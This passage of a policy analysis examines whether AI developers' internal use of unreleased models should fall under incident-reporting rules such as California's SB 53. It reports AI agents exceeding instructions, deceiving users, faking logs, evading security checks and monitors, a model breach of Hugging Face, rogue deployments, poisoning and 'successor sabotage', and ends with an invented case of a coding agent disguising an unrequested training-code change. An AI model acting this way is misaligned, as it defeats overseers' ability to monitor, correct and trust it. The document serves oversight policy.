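Industry clearly shares the worry about trade secrets. In their joint letter, the trade groups argued that developers should be exempt from disclosing trade secrets or security information, rather than having to justify each redaction. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their models and methods secret. The concern may be stronger for internal-only models, since competitors may not know that a model exists or what it can do.

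An SB 53 incident report needs only a short description of the event and a few basic facts. State officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before they share a report, and the Office of Emergency Services must keep such information out of its annual summary. Kwon and Casper cite banking, nuclear power and medicine as precedents for confidential reporting, although they concede that secure facilities and qualified staff are hard to arrange.

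A report with no secrets in it may be too vague to be useful. Arnold and Llerena want officials to learn how hard it was for a model to escape, how the developer detected the escape and whether there had been earlier warnings. An attacker would want some of the same information. This is a strong reason to restrict access to the details and protect them well, but it does not justify withholding the fact that an incident occurred.

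The prediction that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators has less public support. In their letter, as the committee quotes it, the trade groups objected to quarterly filings, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and complained about a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error, but did not predict an overwhelming number of incident reports. They also argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 partly addresses that concern by allowing amended reports, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could file a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with the response to an incident.

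A very broad rule could still produce too many reports. Anthropic reported that a nearly final model worked around a block in about 1% of the everyday uses the company sampled. At that rate, a company with 10,000 similar uses a day would have about 100 events to report. A regulator would probably learn very little from most of them. This is a good reason to require reports only for severe or unusual events, whether the user is an employee or a customer.

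California's legislators have already narrowed SB 53 considerably. In July 2025, the bill covered any theft of model weights, even without an injury, according to an earlier analysis also titled *SB 53*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also covered loss of control that damaged property, and deception that subverted a developer's controls, even if the deception wasn't shown to increase catastrophic risk. By September, legislators had narrowed all three provisions. The committee attributes these and other changes to opponents' concerns.

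The July wording would have made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't have to report its paused model's attempt to disguise its actions from a security check. OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff partly because of that attempt, which suggests the event was not trivial even though it caused no known harm. The state may now be receiving too few reports to learn from, since its official named none at the August hearing.

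### What could justify an exemption

The objections about discouragement, secrecy and volume do not depend on internal use being a test. An incident involving a customer can also expose secrets or lead to a lawsuit, so if these objections justified exempting internal use, they would also justify exempting released models. They better support confidentiality, reasonable deadlines and a severity threshold.

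Only the claims about control and learning are specific enough to internal use to support exempting it altogether. They support an exemption only for a narrow set of activities, such as a few researchers trying a model on an isolated system, recording its behaviour and discarding its output. That is evaluation, whatever the company calls it, and the exemption would still be hard to defend if the model escaped and harmed someone. The justification no longer applies once an employee puts code written by the model into a live service, even if researchers are still studying the model's behaviour.

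## How strong is the case that internal use is the riskiest deployment?

Internal use is risky, but nobody has shown that it is riskier than release. It probably poses more risk of some harms, such as a model corrupting its developer's research, but probably not of others, such as criminals using a model to plan an attack. The case for reporting serious incidents doesn't depend on which is riskier.

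The view that internal use is the riskiest deployment draws mainly on work by Stix and colleagues, Kwon and Casper, and Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. Staff usually get a company's most capable model before anyone else, and may run it with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The model also helps build its successors, so a mistake can spread to them, and outsiders see none of this.

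These researchers mostly do not go as far as calling internal use the riskiest deployment. Delaney and colleagues, for example, say internal models pose risks "distinct from, and sometimes greater than" those of released systems. Delaney and Acharya come closest in their commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), where they say the systems posing the biggest risks to society are the hardest to monitor and secure.

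### Access to the most capable models

Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers will deploy the most advanced future systems inside their own companies first. According to AI Frontiers, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August while holding back another model for months. The unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The size of the lead is less certain. METR based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly on access to the strongest models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had internally. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of METR's report, says none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. That suggests a lead of about three months at most. But a model can be publicly documented without being publicly available.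 Only a few partners could use Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic had already described it in detail. The lead may also have grown since, if Mills's November report of far more powerful unreleased models is right.

The risk of misuse depends on how many people use a model and who they are, as well as on how capable it is. Internal use is much safer in terms of both the number and kind of users. Suppose that one user in a million would try to use a model for a serious attack. A released model with 100 million users would have about 100 would-be attackers, while a company with 5,000 employees would have roughly a 1 in 200 chance of having even one. An employee would have to be 20,000 times as likely as a customer to attempt an attack for the two risks to be equal. These numbers are invented, but the real ratio of customers to employees is also very large, and companies screen the people they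 hire.

The calculation covers only people who misuse a model. A model that acts on its own can also harm people who don't use it. Hugging Face, for example, was not using the models that broke into it. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, draws on that breach in her Fortune commentary *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* to argue that safety tests tied to release dates don't account for how much companies use their latest systems themselves. She says this use can endanger third parties. The breach came from a test, not from staff use, but it shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

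Staff also usually keep using a model after its release, so release adds the risks of public use to those of internal use. The weeks before release could still be the most dangerous if the developer added important safeguards at release, or if outside users then found faults that staff had missed.

### Safeguards and permissions

Customers usually get a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The interface limits and logs what they do, and content filters check the model's output. According to Kwon and Casper, company staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. One model may direct several others with little human supervision, and the group can behave in ways that no single model would.

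The public evidence that internal use involves wide permissions is stronger than the evidence that it lacks misuse filters. Delaney and colleagues document a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, but their examples are evaluations, including a trial of how much it helped people with virology protocols, and don't show staff using it for everyday work. OpenAI's staff now work behind the same misuse filters as the public, so the argument about missing filters no longer applies to every developer.

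Permissions are harder to restrict. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model that automates research needs access to the company's code, training systems and computing power. A company that withheld this access would lose much of the reason for using the model.

Developers can fairly reply that they vet their employees, log their work, and know far more about them than about their customers. But Delaney and colleagues distinguish two threats, an insider who misuses a model and a model that misbehaves without being directed to, and vetting employees addresses only the first. Apollo Research suggests treating a model that misbehaves this way as an insider risk in its own right, because in research settings models have attempted early forms of sabotage, blackmail and copying themselves elsewhere.

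Access controls can fail to stop people too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. This was a security lapse rather than harm from staff use, and it is weak evidence that internal models are easier to steal than released ones. Delaney and colleagues concede that stealing an internal model is probably no easier and may be harder.

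Outsiders have tested how well companies monitor their internal agents, with mixed results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a three-week exercise at Anthropic in which a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. For hard tasks, the most advanced models at the time relied on written reasoning that companies could read, so METR concluded that those models would have great difficulty defeating the monitors. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR ran with a Redwood Research employee and reported in October 2026, also found several new vulnerabilities.

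Another objection is that most internal tasks are routine, which probably does keep the rate of serious problems low. METR found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions on hard tasks, which suggests that drafting an email is much safer than running a long experiment. But a routine task can come with wide permissions, as when an Anthropic employee asked a model to monitor a change to live systems for errors. Companies also have the most reason to give their best model the long, difficult work on which agents misbehave.

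### Mistakes that reach later models

Internal use differs most clearly from release in how a model can influence its successors. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its internal models affects what it can later sell and how soon. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

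An error in one model could spread to its successors. A company might use a model to write some of its successor's training examples, or the program that grades the successor's answers. If the examples or grades are wrong in some consistent way, the successor learns the error. The successor may then help write the tests for the next model, and those tests may miss the same error. By the time somebody notices, the company may have to retrain several models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns of damage to the AI supply chain that is "hard to notice and costly to revert". When a model introduces such errors on purpose, Acharya and Delaney call it "successor sabotage".

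The evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers planted flaws deliberately, not from accidents. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by inserting as few as 100 poisoned examples into its training data. In 2024, other researchers created "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under a particular condition. These experiments show that a small corruption can survive training, but they don't show that a model would introduce one by itself, or that an innocent mistake would last for several generations of models.

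Testing each new model before staff get access only partly addresses the risk. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the concern that harmful goals could emerge and spread during real use without appearing in an audit. A model might consider an ambitious plan only when it has more computing power and freedom than a test would give it. If so, a clean test result would be weaker evidence than it seems that internal use is safe.

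Released models can also pass flaws on to new models, since developers train on web pages and on text that other models wrote. This route is less direct than internal use because a developer can filter what it collects from the web, while an internal research agent may be writing the filter.

### The effect on the pace of AI research

How far an error could spread depends partly on how much AI contributes to research, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free for the work.

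METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

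Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI would then supply about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate.

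Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to more complicated work. Individual productivity is a poor proxy for acceleration. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average productivity gain for staff using Mythos Preview, which is twice the acceleration METR later estimated for the company's models.

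The public also can't check much of the assessment. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

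Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own work had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

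Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed less reserved in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the effect is very recent or the index doesn't capture it.

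The findings at Anthropic and Google DeepMind can both be right, since the companies may use AI differently. Together they suggest that a model can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. The 88% figure may matter more than speed for the spread of errors, because a person who steers a change may notice its errors.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a much more alarming conclusion from METR's work. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

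Even if Mowshowitz is right, a faster pace of research is not itself an incident. It is a gradual trend with no particular event to report and no date of discovery, so periodic reports suit it better. But a faster pace could make other incidents more serious. If progress is twice as fast, a flaw that goes unnoticed for six months can affect as much research as one that used to go unnoticed for a year. A three-month lead over released models also represents as much progress as a six-month lead once did.

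### What outsiders can see

Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders can learn about a released model whether or not its developer cooperates, because customers complain, researchers run experiments, journalists investigate and competitors look for weaknesses. Outsiders have none of these sources for an internal model, so they depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on that choice. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

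The numerical difference is small, but a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depended on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk. A reader with only the public version could not easily have reached that conclusion.

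In its May review, METR (2026) also judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

These reviews are evidence against the claim that outsiders see nothing. System cards, risk reports and METR's visits have made internal use at a few companies much less secret than it was in 2025. But the access is still voluntary. The rules of METR's spring assessment allowed any of the four companies to withdraw without the public finding out, and to redact non-public information about itself. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions.

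Secrecy means that a problem can continue for longer and that other developers with similar models may not learn from it, but it does not make a model more likely to do something harmful. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence that internal use is the riskiest deployment, but strong evidence that regulators need some way to find out about internal use.

### Documented harm and near misses

There is little public evidence that internal use is the riskiest deployment. There seems to be no public case in which employees' ordinary use of an unreleased model caused serious harm outside the company. The worst incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, came from tests. The best-documented failures during staff use, such as those that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, caused little known damage.

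The largest collection is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents (21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI post) and believes that most of those 24 occurred in real use. Another 18 came from METR's own evaluations, and companies shared the remaining 2 anonymously. Mythos Preview accounts for 13 cases. Only Anthropic's staff and a few partners could use that model, so most of its real-use cases probably involved staff.

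In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived somebody. In 5, its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases if companies had applied it. That conclusion is less reassuring now, because METR later found that agents in the Hugging Face breach had faked parts of their own activity logs.

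The catalogue can't show how often such events happen or which developer has the most. Anthropic appears in it most often, largely because it publishes more. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't report.

In the same project, METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the company's defences. METR did not find that any agents had done this, and it was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, so its conclusion about robustness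 may already be out of date.

Developers' own assessments have been more reassuring, at least for older models. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The assessment covered internal and external use together, so it doesn't show which was riskier.

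### Why reporting does not depend on the comparison with release

The evidence is enough to call internal use risky, because staff give capable agents access to important systems, agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and monitoring has weaknesses. The lack of a known disaster is a reason to doubt that serious harm is common, but it doesn't show that serious harm is unlikely as models improve.

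Whether internal use is riskier than release depends on the kind of harm. Release is almost certainly riskier when the harm is deliberate misuse, because it gives many more people access, including hostile ones. Internal use is probably riskier when the harm is sabotage of AI research, because customers' agents normally can't reach a developer's training systems. The risk of accidents caused by an agent acting alone depends on how many agents are running and what they can reach, and no public data allow a fair comparison. Nobody has a common scale for adding up these harms, so the claim that internal use is the riskiest deployment is at best a reasonable guess about the future.

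A duty to report serious incidents needs much less support than the claim that internal use is the riskiest deployment. It makes sense if internal use can cause serious harm and if reports would give officials useful information they might not otherwise get. Neither condition requires internal use to be riskier than release. Toner points out that governments oversee the internal operations of chemical plants and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, as well as their products. A chemical plant should report a toxic leak even if its products injure more people each year than its leaks do.

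If internal use is only a tenth as likely as release to cause a serious incident, officials should expect about a tenth as many reports from it, but each incident would be just as serious. Each report might also be more useful, because perhaps only the developer's staff will know that an internal agent has damaged a safety test, whereas a customer or journalist may reveal an injury caused by a released model.

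Whether internal use is the riskiest deployment matters more for deciding where regulators should put their limited staff, or whether a developer should need approval before employees use a model, than for deciding whether incidents must be reported. Even if internal use were the riskiest, that alone would not justify a reporting duty. A separate report might add little if government inspectors already worked inside the company and saw every incident.

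## What could a reporting rule for internal use look like?

An incident-reporting rule could require a short confidential notice whenever a frontier model causes serious harm or gets past its developer's controls, whether staff were testing the model or working with it. Such a rule would not have to define when testing becomes internal use. That boundary matters more for regular reports on internal models, because a developer has to know which models to include. Researchers, OpenAI and the state of California have proposed changes, but none has become law.

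### Five tests for when internal use begins

A legislature could decide whether internal use counts as deployment based on how many people use the model, how many days they have had access, what permissions the model has, whether anyone relies on its output, or whether it is used for particular kinds of task. A developer could get around any of these tests, and each would also cover some low-risk activity.

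A threshold of 100 users would be easy to check against a company's access records, but a developer could easily stay under it by giving the model to 99 people, or to three people who each run a large team of agents. OpenAI has already assembled 10,000 agents for one mathematical problem, so the number of people is a poor measure of how much work a model does. The threshold would also cover a company-wide trial of a tool that summarises meetings. Counting users makes most sense if the worry is that a user will misuse the model, since that risk grows with the number of people who have access.

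Duration is even easier to manipulate. Staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before it was announced, so a rule that began after 30 days would have covered only the last 12. A developer could also try to restart the count by giving staff a new snapshot. Kwon and Casper point out that one internal system can split into several variants for different purposes, so a company might never use a single version for 30 days. Yet the rule would cover an old model that a researcher keeps on an isolated machine for comparison. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this lower priority than what the models do, how autonomous they are and how the company monitors them.

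Permissions are a better guide to the damage a model could do. A rule might apply once a model can change live code, launch a training run or read customers' data, and investigators could often check this afterwards from access records. But a developer could withhold the permissions and have an employee paste in the model's commands, or let the model pass instructions to an older agent that has the permissions. Kwon and Casper describe internal set-ups in which one system decides which others to call, so the model that makes a decision may not be the one that carries it out. A permissions test would also cover some evaluations, because testers may give a model wide permissions to see what it does with them. Covering these evaluations is reasonable if the permissions reach real systems, but a nuisance if the test runs on an isolated copy of them.

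A test based on whether the company relies on the model's output comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "use". But it depends on the company's own account. The company could call every project a pilot, or argue that an employee reviewed the output and made the real decision. The test could also cover a researcher who keeps one useful chart from an experiment. The computing limit that Kwon and Casper offer as an alternative would not depend on the company's account, and it would also restrict how long a company could run a model before meeting security requirements.

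The reliance test can also miss incidents involving agents. If an agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, nobody has relied on the deletion. A sensible version of the test would cover any case where somebody gave the model a task because they wanted the result, even if they did not want the action that went wrong.

### Privileged tasks

Charnock and colleagues look instead at the kind of task. They define an internally deployed model as one that a laboratory uses for "privileged tasks", which "materially shape the developer's AI research, development, or operational infrastructure". They list six kinds:

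- AI research and development;
- machine learning engineering;
- generating training data;
- evaluating models;
- alignment and safety research;
- maintaining the core infrastructure for development and deployment.

The definition includes released models. Charnock and colleagues argue that officials need to know how much autonomy a model has inside a company, and what controls it is under, whether or not customers can also use it. They treat unreleased models as a separate topic with some risks of its own. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced unreleased models can do, and therefore what a thief could do with one.

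A developer could exploit the word "materially" if an agent made a thousand small changes to the company's code, because none might matter much alone. Some risky work also falls outside the list, such as comparing job applicants or analysing customers' private messages. But the rule could also cover too much. Most AI-assisted engineering at a developer could qualify, because the list is broad and released models count. For example, asking a public chatbot to fix a small bug in a training program is machine learning engineering, though "materially" should exclude the most trivial cases.

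The more serious gap is that an incident rule covering only privileged tasks would miss breaches by models that are taking a test. "Evaluating models" is a privileged task only when the model helps to run the evaluation, as when an unreleased Anthropic model ran one on four internal snapshots. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so the rule would not have covered that breach.

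For regular reports, the most promising test seems to be one that combines permissions and privileged tasks. A developer would report on any model that can change important systems or that does privileged work, however few people use it. An incident rule doesn't need any of these tests, because it can depend on what happened rather than why the model was running. SB 53's incident rule already works this way. The harder problem is deciding which events are worth reporting.

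### Who would report what

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed its own reporting rule for internal use to California, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The table compares its request with four proposals from researchers. In every case, the developer would make the report. Kwon and Casper set out options without recommending any.

| Proposal | What developers would report | To whom | How fast | Confidentiality |
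|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | Events that would change officials' or the public's understanding of risk | A state agency, which could share reports with other governments | Quickly for the most severe events; otherwise a short notice can come first | Confidential, but officials could publish warnings where appropriate |
| Charnock and colleagues | Internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance, including recent incidents | The public, regulators and trusted outside evaluators | After a significant change, and at least every 90 days | A public summary, with sensitive details kept private |
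| Delaney and colleagues | Why the riskiest internal model is safe to use | Regulators in California, New York and the EU, with a public summary | When a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use | Indicators of insider threats mainly for regulators |
| Kwon and Casper | Options include evaluation data, methods and logs | Regulators | Regularly, or when an ability, use or pattern of incidents triggers an assessment | Confidential |
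| OpenAI's request | Conduct that could break through an outsider's security and compromise its confidential information | OES, under SB 53 | Presumably SB 53's 15 days | Presumably SB 53's exemption from public records law |

Only Arnold and Llerena's proposal and OpenAI's request are mainly about incidents. The others would inform officials about normal internal use, which they would need to know about to understand an incident report. For example, a notice that an agent had edited training code would mean little to an official who did not know whether the company allowed agents to do that.

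### Reporting what would change the understanding of risk

Under current state laws, a developer whose model has harmed nobody must report an event only if it involved deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the report before they can judge either point. Arnold and Llerena would instead make reporting depend on whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk.

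They suggest that information should qualify if it is unexpected, suggests advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity, or shows that safety or security measures failed. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but a developer could no longer avoid reporting by showing that its model had been open about what it did.

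This test would very probably have covered the long-running model that OpenAI paused, because the company had not foreseen the behaviour, the model got around a security check, and OpenAI had to build new safeguards. The test would cover the Hugging Face breach even more clearly.

The weak point is the word "unexpected". A developer that publishes a long list of ways its model might misbehave could later claim that it expected everything on the list. Anthropic has reported that one model worked around a block in about 1% of the everyday uses it sampled, so another such workaround would hardly be unexpected. Leaving it unreported is reasonable if it is trivial, but not if it is dangerous. A dangerous workaround should still qualify as a safety failure, but only if the law also specified how serious a failure must be.

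Arnold and Llerena expect the list of reportable events to change as officials learn, and would give an agency limited power to revise it. An event that is alarming in 2026 may be routine and well understood in 2028. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports. For small failures, an agency would probably learn more from a quarterly count than from hundreds of nearly identical notices.

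They justify the wide scope by keeping the basic report as light as it is under current laws and reserving the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. This is sensible because a developer has less reason to dispute whether an event qualifies when the form takes an hour to complete.

A basic notice would leave out the most important information about a serious event. Arnold and Llerena want to know what instructions and incentives the model had, how its safeguards differed from those on released models, and how long the developer took to notice the problem and stop it. They also want to know whether harm is continuing and when the developer plans to restart. Since officials may not know what to ask until after an accident, they would need power to investigate.

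Arnold and Llerena would allow a developer that is still containing an incident to send a simple notice first and a full report once it has resolved the problem, or when officials ask. They do not set a number of days, so legislators would have to add a deadline for the notice. Otherwise, a company could delay it until the problem was resolved.

They would also let reports be shared more widely than SB 53's internal-use summaries are. Governors and legislatures would receive information to guide policy, and the federal government anything that bears on national security. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows confidentiality agreements with countries outside the Union, so American and European officials could exchange some reports. Companies exposed to the same software flaw could be warned. Wider sharing makes a report more useful but also raises the chance of a leak, so a developer would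 reasonably want to know the confidentiality rules before filing a detailed report.

### Regular reports on internal models

The four kinds of information that Charnock and colleagues want would mean a long questionnaire, so they identify four questions to put first:

1. What concerning behaviour does the company monitor for, and how would it respond?
2. How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
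3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most original. Officials could tell from a falling share of human review that errors in training code had become easier to miss. A company can also give a percentage without revealing a trade secret. But a high percentage could be misleading if reviewers approved changes after a few seconds, so the question also covers review methods.

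Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report over a section in a model's system card. A system card usually appears at release and covers one model, so it can miss internal research that does not lead directly to a product. They accept that a "significant change" is hard to define, and that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports. They expect the main burden to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Many companies should already have the evaluation results and safety arguments that later reports would draw on.

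They also acknowledge that officials could not easily verify what a company wrote. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on the record and could embarrass the company later. This argument is more convincing for a public report than for a confidential one.

The guide by Delaney and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is meant to let developers write one report instead of three to meet the requirements on internal use in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The requirements overlap enough to make this practical. For example, according to Charnock and colleagues, the Code already requires model reports to describe how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

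Under the guide, the developer would argue in the report that the new model is safe to use internally and include indicators of risk from both misbehaving models and malicious insiders. It could generally limit the report to its most capable or riskiest internal model. As Charnock and colleagues describe the proposal, the developer would update the report when a change undermined the earlier safety argument, and the level of detail would depend on how much the model's abilities or risk had increased. If a model had barely changed, the developer could mostly confirm the previous report in its quarterly report.

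This approach avoids counting users or days, but the developer still decides when a model is "substantially" riskier. Charnock and colleagues would reduce that discretion by requiring a report on any new kind of privileged task, even if the developer thought its existing safety argument covered it.

Kwon and Casper discuss a trigger that could connect regular reports with incidents. A pattern of small failures could require a new assessment even if no single failure was serious. If an agent exceeded its instructions 20 times in a month, officials would learn of the trend without receiving 20 separate reports. Thresholds are hard to choose because they must be difficult for companies to manipulate and practical for officials to keep up to date. If a trigger depends on an evaluation, for example, a company could train its model to score below the threshold.

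Kwon and Casper's most demanding option is continuous oversight. Companies would keep logs of changes, evaluations and incidents that regulators could audit, and inspectors might visit periodically. This would suit systems that change every day, but it would cost more and require officials who can understand what they inspect. Kwon and Casper also suggest that confidential reports could include the data behind a company's conclusions, which would make the reports easier to check than SB 53's summaries.

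A reporting rule needs penalties to work. Kwon and Casper mention fines based on revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until the company complies with the rules on internal use. The release ban, like the one in the federal bill, would have no effect on a model used only internally. Officials would also have to discover violations, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

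### OpenAI's request

OpenAI published its request on 21 August, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls. Constantin says OpenAI is the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

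The monitoring duty would be a real addition, because a reporting rule does little good if a developer never notices the event.

But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" seems to include near misses, but the rest of the definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach and excludes most other events that have worried researchers. The takeover of the German wiki would probably not qualify, since nobody has reported that the agents obtained confidential information. OpenAI's paused model would not qualify either, because it evaded OpenAI's own security check.

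Under OpenAI's definition, damage inside the developer would never count, however large, and neither would an agent sabotaging a safety test or secretly altering a future model. Because of these gaps, the definition would be a poor replacement for SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, though it would be a useful addition.

### Whether any bill has adopted the proposals

Legislators could begin by restoring the broader categories of critical safety incident that they cut from SB 53 in 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have approved the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

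The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is mainly a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, so it starts from the existing system of confidential reports to OES within 15 days. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Triage would matter much more if California adopted a test like Arnold and Llerena's, because an agency that received hundreds of basic notices a month would need a quick way to find the few that required an investigation.

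California issued its recommendations on 18 November 2026, after an executive order in September. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted OES and four outside experts, including the AI governance scholars Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson. According to the Governor of California, the resulting report calls for expanded incident reporting and for transparency about automated AI research, which would reveal a large part of internal use. Under its recommendations, companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

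An expanded reporting duty would support the shutdown power, because officials cannot order a company to stop an internal model if they do not know it is causing trouble. A report that arrives 15 days after discovery would usually be too late for an emergency.

At an Assembly hearing about SB 53 on 27 October, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said lawmakers would put forward a package of bills when the new session began, and members asked AI companies to help write the new rules (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

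Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the state's recommendations, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. He planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed, which he thought could happen within months. He did not name the lawmakers, and it is unclear whether any of the drafts would change SB 53's list of reportable incidents or adopt one of the researchers' tests.

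Two recently signed California laws could make incident reports more reliable. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. As the Governor describes them, neither law defines a new kind of reportable incident, but auditors could check whether a company's account of an internal failure was accurate.

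### An invented case: the coding agent

The following case is invented. A large frontier developer is using an unreleased model as a coding agent. The model is well above the computing thresholds in California and the EU. Four engineers, one of whom works in Dublin, have had it for two weeks. On 1 March 2027, an engineer asks the agent to speed up the program that loads training data. The agent does this, but it also changes a setting in the training code that nobody asked it to touch. It mentions the change near the end of a long summary that the engineer does not read, and an automated reviewer approves the change.

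On 9 March, a colleague notices that the company's next model is learning badly and traces the problem to the new setting. The company throws away eight days of training that had cost $3 million. The error harms nobody outside the company.

Under a test based on 100 users or 30 days, this case would come too early to count as internal use. A test based on permissions would cover it because the agent could edit training code, and the definition of privileged tasks would cover it too. It is less obvious whether anyone relied on the agent, since nobody wanted the new setting. But the engineer gave the agent the job to get a faster program, so this was internal use in the ordinary sense.

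The result under each reporting rule depends partly on whether the agent was open about what it did. The table therefore includes a second version of the case, in which the agent disguised the change as routine formatting to get it past the automated reviewer.

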